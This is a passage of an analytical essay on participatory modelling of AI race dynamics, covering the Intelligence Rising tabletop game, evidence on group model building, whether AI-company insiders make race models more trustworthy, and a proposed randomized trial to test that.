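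Nobody had validated the bund model in the conventional way when the group presented it to about 200 visitors in October 2008. The local council later agreed to spend £800,000 on two embankments, according to the Ryedale Flood Research Group's *News & Events*. The scheme that followed included a storage reservoir, more than 300 small leaky dams and 40,000 trees. The British government's *Slowing the Flow scheme helped avoid Christmas flooding* reports that it reduced the flow of a flood in December 2015 by 15 to 20 percent. About half of the reduction came from the reservoir and half from the other measures, according to both that source and Forest Research's *Slowing the Flow at Pickering*. The estimate comes from the partnership behind the scheme. It supports the idea of holding water upstream, but it doesn't test the bund model's predictions.

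### Playing the AI race

Intelligence Rising is a tabletop game about the AI race, described by Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues (2024) in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics*. Two teams usually play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Alphabet and Tencent. Each turn represents two years:

1. Each team chooses up to two policy actions of any kind, from recruiting researchers to blockading Taiwan.
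2. It divides its research capacity among projects, including work on safety.
3. It decides whether to keep its actions or research secret.
4. A facilitator works out the results of all the teams' choices together. These depend on the teams' budgets and their diplomatic, military and cyber power, and often on dice.

Research advances along two paths, one for language and models of the world and one for learning in increasingly complex environments. The fourth and highest level is "radically transformative AI", which would change society as much as farming or the steam engine did. Every team that deploys such a system rolls dice to find out whether it is safe, and a single unsafe system leads to a bad ending.

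This rule favours the disputed view that extra developers add to the total danger. If each system has an 80 percent chance of being safe, the world has an 80 percent chance of avoiding a bad ending with one developer, but only a 64 percent chance with two. Whether danger adds up this way is one of the assumptions that change the results of Gan's model of racing laboratories.

The 2024 study covers 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, totaling almost 200 hours. Most games outside conferences had 8 to 12 players. In at least ten games, more than half of the players worked in AI development or governance.

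Alexander Saeri, a researcher who had not run any of the games, used a structured process to question three senior facilitators about what decision-makers need to know, which events kept recurring, and how their own views had changed. He gave each facilitator notes on the games they had run. Each listed answers independently, and then all three worked together to group them. But facilitators had filled in the standard record form for only 17 of the 43 games, so the findings depend heavily on memory.

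The facilitators remembered companies that stressed safety to governments but often neglected it in their own research. Governments usually reacted to the last problem instead of preparing for the next. Theft of AI secrets was very common, and in quite a few games the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. Good outcomes almost always required coordination, and pausing before the highest level often helped. But few games had an agreement to slow down or develop the technology jointly, and teams commonly broke those agreements. No team delayed deploying its final system because of immediate safety concerns, although facilitators explicitly offered that choice in almost every game.

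Some of these patterns come partly from the game's design. Gruetzemacher and colleagues built the game so that companies race ahead and create problems unless governments act early, so the finding that governments were slow is less informative. The same three people helped design the game, ran it and wrote the study, and they learned from each other's sessions.

The finding that China tends to take safety seriously calls for even more caution. The in-person games took place in Europe, the United States and Singapore, and the players were mostly European and North American. Their choices are better evidence of how such people imagine the Chinese government than of how it would behave.

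### From game records to decision rules

Players of Intelligence Rising can invent actions the designers never considered, but the designers decide how technology advances and what counts as winning, and the facilitator decides what most actions achieve. Players did sometimes influence the structure. For example, the designers added a separate mechanism for computing power at one participant's request. Co-construction, in which participants build the simulation together, would make such requests a regular part of the work and let people from companies and governments challenge rules such as the separate safety rolls.

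The games could still help supply decision rules for an agent-based model. Suppose 40 teams, each from a different game, could have delayed their final system and none did. If the games were independent, the true rate of delay among such players could still be as high as about 7 percent, at the 95 percent confidence level. A modeller could start with a range of 0 to 7 percent rather than picking a number for convenience. The range would apply only to similar players under the same winning conditions.

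More useful rules would need better records. For every decision, a facilitator could write down who was ahead, how much safety research each team had done, what the deciding team knew about its rivals, what it chose and why. A modeller could use 30 games to estimate how often teams cut safety work when they are behind, then predict the choices in the next ten before anyone plays them. The rule would pass only if it predicted those choices better than a rule that ignored who was ahead. The same records would show whether language models play the roles as people do.

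Barreteau's work suggests a way to test the rules with the players. Researchers could write a simple simulation that follows the rules of Intelligence Rising, let it play one of the companies, and ask people who have worked at such a company what it gets wrong. *Agent-Based Participatory Simulations* (Guyot and Honiden, 2006) proposes merging the game and the simulation completely. A computer could then record every choice, so researchers would not have to rely on a facilitator's memory.

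Even a rule that predicted players well would need to be compared with the behaviour of real companies. A model in which companies never hold back a finished system would fit the endings of these games, but it would not fit a decision OpenAI made. Reuters reported in September 2026 that the company had shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra after weak results in alignment tests. The rule might still be right about the final stage of a race, when much more is at stake, but the modeller would have to restrict it to that stage and find another rule for the earlier ones.

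## Whether participation makes a model more credible

Government officials will probably trust a race model more if they hear that people from AI companies helped build it. They may be right to, because the companies' staff may have corrected a bad assumption. But the staff may also have added one that suits their employer, and the model would look just as credible.

### Being trusted and deserving it

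*Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries* (Cash, Clark and colleagues, 2002) argues that information tends to influence decisions only if its users find it salient, credible and legitimate. Information is salient if it bears on a choice the user faces, credible if the user thinks it is scientifically plausible and technically adequate, and legitimate if the user thinks the process behind it was fair and took their concerns into account.

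Users can judge the same model differently. Few can check the science themselves, so they often judge credibility "by proxy", from who took part and which organisations were involved. Oliver and Pearce, in *Under what conditions is science considered relevant and authoritative in policymaking?*, write that these perceptions determine whether evidence gets used. Whether a model shapes a law can therefore depend on whether officials trust it rather than on how good it is.

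Being trusted is easily confused with deserving trust. For Cash and colleagues, information is credible if a user *perceives* that it meets scientific standards. *From regional climate models to usable information* borrows their definition but omits the user's perception, so information is credible if it meets the standards.

Suppose two teams write the same race model, line for line, one working with staff from companies A and B for six months and the other using only public documents. The two models will make the same predictions and the same mistakes. A regulator who doesn't know that they match could reasonably prefer the first, since A's staff may have caught errors that outsiders would miss. That reason disappears once the regulator learns that the code is identical, because any assumption that A's staff were right to approve is also in the second model.

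The two models can still differ in legitimacy. Company A may accept a rule based on a model it had a chance to challenge, and fight the same rule if it were based on the other team's model. This matters to a regulator, but it doesn't affect which forecasts to believe.

Some accounts say participation mainly makes information more relevant. *Institutional partnerships enable long-term use of Earth observations in water security* attributes the relevance of services to designing them with their users, and their credibility to working with leading scientists. Policymakers may not use these categories. *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)* draws on more than 70 interviews about urban water and proposes applicability, comprehensiveness, timing and accessibility instead. Meeting these four criteria would not ensure that a model forecasts accurately.

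### From insider knowledge to warranted trust

The case that participation makes a model deserve more trust has five premises:

1. Insiders know how their company makes decisions.
2. They will describe those decisions truthfully.
3. Modellers can turn what they say into rules.
4. Those rules make the model's outputs more accurate.
5. Users are then right to trust the model more.

The argument needs all five to be true. If each had an 80 percent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance that all five were true would be only 33 percent.

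Insiders know things that outsiders don't. Gruetzemacher and colleagues warn that people who see only public information probably have a limited or flawed picture of AI development. Stand-ins are an imperfect substitute for insiders. In their game about the AI race, even American players found it hard to switch quickly between playing presidents of different parties.

But people's knowledge of their own organisation is uneven. *How Do We Learn from System Dynamics Models?* (O'Neill, Keith and colleagues, 2026) reports Jay Forrester's view that people store rich and fairly reliable information about how a system is put together, but are bad at working out how it will behave. A modeller should therefore ask A's engineers what happens after a failed test, and use the simulation to work out the consequences. The engineers' knowledge is weakest for the decision that matters most, which is whether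 to release a system that could end the race. No company has yet had to make that decision, so an executive who describes it is only guessing.

Whether insiders tell the truth depends on who is listening and what they could lose. The farmers in Senegal who asked researchers to wipe the game board had apparently played frankly enough to worry about their neighbours seeing it. Company staff have more at stake, because a model could influence the rules their employer must follow.

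A small distortion in the figures a company reports can change a model's advice. Gan's advice on where to find extra compute for safety research changes once capability research takes more than 64 percent of a company's compute. A company that uses 70 percent for capability research could report 60 by counting some of it as product development. The advice would then be to take the compute from customers and not from capability research.

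Modellers can turn what people say into rules, as the irrigation model in Senegal shows, but it is harder to tell how much of a rule comes from the participants. *Group Model Building*, a working review of 81 projects by Rouwette, Vennix and van Mullekom, includes 52 that built quantitative models with people other than students. Only 31 of these were explicitly reported to have involved participants in writing the equations or supplying numbers for them. In nine of those 31, consultants wrote the equations and participants could only suggest changes.

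Insiders may also disagree. Suppose A has fallen behind B, and three executives rank their options:

| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of products | Cut tests | Delay the release | Buy chips |
| Head of safety | Delay the release | Buy chips | Cut tests |
| Head of research | Buy chips | Cut tests | Delay the release |

Two of company A's three executives prefer cutting tests to delaying, two prefer delaying to buying chips, and two prefer buying chips to cutting tests. Each executive's ranking is consistent, but a majority vote gives no consistent ranking for the company, which is known as the Condorcet paradox. Le Pira, Inturri and colleagues (2016), in *Avoiding the "Condorcet paradox" in stakeholder networks for participatory decision-making*, simulate groups whose members repeatedly adopt the rankings of influential neighbours with similar views.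 The paradox disappears and the groups end up largely in agreement. But the members learn nothing new about the options, so their agreement is not evidence that the shared ranking is good. It would be better to model the three executives as separate agents and find out whose view usually wins.

Even a correct rule can make a model's output worse if it removes one of two errors that cancelled out. Suppose A really delays two products a year by two months each, while the model has four delays of one month, so both total four months. If A's staff correct the number of delays but nobody corrects their length, the model's total falls to two months. Better rules should still help more often than they hurt. Researchers could test whether they do, but they have almost always tested something else.

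### What evaluations have measured

The best-known evidence comes from group model building. Rouwette, Vennix and van Mullekom reviewed 107 cases in *Group model building effectiveness* (2002), 88 percent of which had positive results. In the abstract, they call the wide variety in how researchers reported and assessed the cases "clearly an undesirable state of affairs".

The earlier version with 81 projects gives detailed counts. A project appears in the table only if its report mentions the outcome.

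| Outcome | Projects where it happened | Projects where it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Participants gained insight | 67 | 4 |
| Communication improved | 31 | 1 |
| Participants were committed to the results | 27 | 3 |
| Participants reached consensus | 27 | 3 |
| The organisation made changes | 33 | 3 |

The review prints a total of 37 for consensus, but its own breakdown, 18 qualitative and nine quantitative assessments, adds up to 27.

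These numbers rest mostly on subjective assessments. Of the 81 projects, 67 were assessed through qualitative case studies, and most of the other 14 relied on questionnaires that participants filled in afterwards. Rouwette and colleagues warn that failures may go unpublished, and that clients and consultants may both play down bad results to save face. Only two projects measured insight and consensus objectively. Insight rose significantly in both, but consensus did not rise significantly in one, and in the other it rose for the group's goals but not for its strategies. Participants' own reports may therefore make consensus look more common than it is.

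Scott, Cavana and Cameron (2016), in *Recent evidence on the effectiveness of group model building*, found at least 45 quantitative studies published since 1987. They conclude that the evidence supports using the method to improve communication and agreement, with some evidence that it does this better than ordinary facilitation. They also ask for more objective measures to supplement surveys.

Rouwette, Vennix and Felling (2009), in *On Evaluating the Performance of Problem Structuring Methods*, list 11 goals of group model building, including commitment, shared language, consensus and further use of the method. Predictive accuracy is not one of them. This is reasonable for a method meant to help a group act together, but it means that success at group model building is little evidence that the model's forecasts are accurate.

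The newest review, by O'Neill and colleagues, has the same gap. It covers 32 studies of what people learn from system-dynamics models. People helped to build a model in 16 of them, but only one of those 16 measured the quality of their later decisions, compared with eight of the 19 studies of ready-made models. All the studies that measured decisions were experiments, so they provide no evidence from real organisations that working with a model leads to better decisions. A single researcher classified the studies, so the exact counts are debatable, but a difference of one or two would hardly matter.

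Measuring learning can even hide a bad model. In 13 of the 32 studies, researchers scored people's understanding from diagrams of cause and effect, typically by comparing these with an expert's diagram. That works if the expert is right, but no race model is known to be right, so people who learned from a wrong one would score well for adopting its mistakes.

### What happens with a comparison group

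Participation looks less beneficial in controlled comparisons than in the case studies. In *Potential benefits of model use in group model building*, McCardle-Keurentjes, Rouwette and colleagues (2018) had people play a manager at the *Saturday Evening Post*. Each member of a group had private information that the others needed. Some groups received only the minutes of a meeting, some built a causal diagram, some received a finished diagram, and some received the finished diagram and all the information.

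Using a model had no effect on how much importance people attached to the critical information, how well they understood the model's structure, or how confident they were. But among those who built a diagram, these three measures were substantially correlated. This correlation comes from one experiment, so it is only weak evidence that building a model makes confidence go along with understanding. If it does, that would count in favour of participation, because the most confident participants would tend to be the ones who understood the problem.

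*Is Group Model Building worthwhile?* compares 13 groups that used the method with 13 that did not, on the quality of their decisions and how good the members thought those decisions were. In the preliminary results, neither set of groups did better.

*Group Model Building Wins* (Dwyer and Stave, 2008) compared two groups in Las Vegas that advised local governments on urban growth. The group that built a model scored higher on consensus, commitment, communication and every other measure of process or results. It also discussed causes before solutions, whereas the other group spent less than 5 percent of its discussion on causes. But the modelling group was made up of local-government staff and met 42 times, while the other was made up of citizens and met 21 times. Dwyer and Stave also ran the modelling group themselves and then judged the results.

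Some researchers doubt that experiments are the right test. Colin Eden, who develops similar methods, argues that an experiment has to simplify the messy situations in which people use these methods, and may remove whatever makes the methods work. His objection is fair for a short exercise about a magazine but weaker for a test of accuracy, because people can still check the predictions of a model built in a messy situation.

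### How much an endorsement is worth

Without direct evidence of a model's accuracy, an official has to decide how much weight to give company staff's approval of it. That depends on how often staff would approve a bad model. Suppose the official starts by thinking the model is equally likely to be good or bad.

| Chance that staff approve a good model | Chance that staff approve a bad model | Chance that an approved model is good |
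|---|---|---|
| 90% | 30% | 75% |
| 90% | 80% | 53% |
| 50% | 80% | 38% |

In the first row, the staff are fairly discerning, so their approval is useful. In the second, they approve nearly everything. The third row could describe a case where good models tend to recommend strict rules and bad ones tend to recommend leaving companies alone, so approval should make the official less confident. Approval should raise the official's confidence most when the model's conclusions would cost the company money.

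Involving a company's decision-makers to make a model more relevant can also make it less credible. Cash and colleagues observe that people discount results if they think "interests" rather than "science" determined them. A model that A's executives helped to build might persuade other executives but make everyone else distrust it.

### Why AI companies are difficult participants

Only a few companies lead AI development, and only a few people at each take part in release decisions. Insiders who refuse to help are therefore hard to replace, and those who agree are hard to keep anonymous. The most useful facts are often secret. For example, Anthropic has published the share of its research compute used for safety, but only for one week, and an employee who supplied the figures for other weeks might be breaking a contract.

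American competition law is another obstacle. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, explains that fear of an investigation, even if unfounded, may discourage companies from working together on safety. A workshop in which A and B explained how they would respond to each other's next product could raise concerns about sharing competitively sensitive information, and one in which they negotiated a pause could raise concerns about restricting output. Felstead notes that Anthropic has asked regulators to clarify what companies may do together.

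Companies can also bias a model in their favour without saying anything false. In Pickering, residents improved the flood model by changing the question it addressed. With the same power, AI companies might replace the question of whether to limit training runs with the question of how quickly governments should fund safety research. Every number in the resulting model could be accurate, but the model would not assess the policy the companies dislike. Company staff should be able to challenge rules and supply evidence, but somebody else should choose the question and publish the answer.

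### Other participants and private answers

Modellers can consult people other than current staff who know part of what happens inside companies or have a claim to be heard. These people's interests differ.

| Participants | What they could contribute | Reason for caution |
|---|---|---|
| Former staff | How past decisions were made | Their knowledge ages, and they may hold shares or a grudge |
| Outside evaluators | What companies do after a bad test result | Companies may be paying them |
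| Regulators | How companies respond to rules and inspections | They may overrate their own influence |
| Investors | What boards and shareholders reward | They profit if the company grows |
| Affected members of the public | Which harms a model should count | Most have no view of internal decisions |

Evaluators are an appealing choice because they see several companies. Dave and colleagues note the conflict of interest when evaluators take money from companies they assess. They also mention that a group of evaluators has proposed minimum conditions covering access to models, payment and when to withdraw from a case. People who live near a data centre or fear losing their job can't say how A schedules its tests, but they can speak for interests that are left out when a model measures welfare only by developers' profits, as Han's race game does.

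A mixture of participants helps most when their biases point in different directions. If a current employee and a critical former employee independently say that failed tests usually delay a release by a month, their agreement is much better evidence than agreement between two current employees.

Interviewing companies separately would keep company A from hearing company B's plans and stop participants from performing for each other. An intermediary could then give the modellers only combined figures. With two companies this fails, because A can work out B's number by doubling the average and subtracting its own. Even with six, a company that knows roughly what four of its rivals do could estimate the fifth. The modellers could publish wide ranges, or keep the figures private and use them only to set the model's rules, though outsiders could not then check those rules.

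Anonymous surveys have a similar weakness when there are few people to ask. In one standard technique, each person secretly flips a coin, says "yes" if it lands heads, and answers truthfully if it lands tails. Nobody can tell whether a particular "yes" came from the coin, but the researcher can estimate the true share by doubling the share of "yes" answers and subtracting one. Suppose a researcher asks 40 people whether their company has ever shortened a safety test to meet a deadline, and 26 say yes. The estimate is 30 percent, but the 95 percent confidence interval runs from almost zero to about 60 percent. The interval would be much narrower with 1,000 people, but no company has that many people deciding when to release a model.

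A modest first step would be to show insiders an existing model. Dave and colleagues ran several tests on their benchmark simulation, but none involved asking people at AI companies whether they recognise their own incentives in it. One of its assumptions, about how far consumers trust published scores, draws on other researchers' interviews with practitioners.

Researchers could do the missing check with little effort by giving strategy staff the same monthly briefing that the simulated companies receive and asking each person privately how they would change spending on research, safety and products. They could also ask about the fixed rule that gives benchmarks 80 percent of the weight in directing research. If staff at rival companies independently put the figure nearer 40, the researchers should at least rerun the simulation with that value. It would be weaker evidence if staff only said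 that they recognised their company in the simulation, since people readily accept flattering descriptions of themselves.

### A comparison that would settle it

O’Neill and colleagues propose randomly assigning people either to build a model or to use a ready-made one with the same content. That would show which activity teaches them more. To find out whether participation makes models more accurate, researchers would have to assign modelling teams at random instead:

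1. Give every team the same question, public data, software and budget. Each team builds a model and deposits its forecasts.
2. Draw lots. Half the teams spend 40 hours with company staff, and the other half spend 40 hours with outside experts.
3. Let every team revise its model and deposit new forecasts of the same outcomes, such as compute spending, release dates and announced delays. The researchers register these outcomes and the scoring rule before the study begins.
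4. After a year, have people who don't know which teams met company staff score both sets of forecasts.
5. Show the revised forecasts to officials, and tell a random half of them how each team worked. Record how far each official's own estimate moves towards the forecast.

Step 2 includes outside experts because any team might improve after 40 more hours of discussion. Step 5 measures trust separately from accuracy. Officials may rely more on a model when they know that insiders helped. That extra trust is at least partly warranted if the insiders' teams forecast better. If they don't, officials are responding only to the knowledge that insiders took part.

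Collecting forecasts before and after the meetings greatly reduces the number of teams the study needs. If teams' errors typically vary by 30 percent around the average, researchers would need about 36 teams in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent difference. If comparing each team with its own earlier forecasts reduces the variation to 15 percent, about ten teams in each half would be enough.

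A team may score well because an employee knows the date of A's next release, without having a better model of how A makes decisions. The researchers should therefore also score forecasts about companies whose staff did not take part, and about decisions that nobody had made when the teams deposited their forecasts.

All the teams would also be forecasting the same year, and one unexpected event could favour either half, so a single round would not be decisive. An industry with dozens of companies and monthly public data, such as airlines, would suit a first trial. The trial could show whether insiders improve forecasts under favourable conditions, though not whether AI executives are as frank as airline managers. If insiders don't improve forecasts there, there would be little reason to expect better from AI companies.
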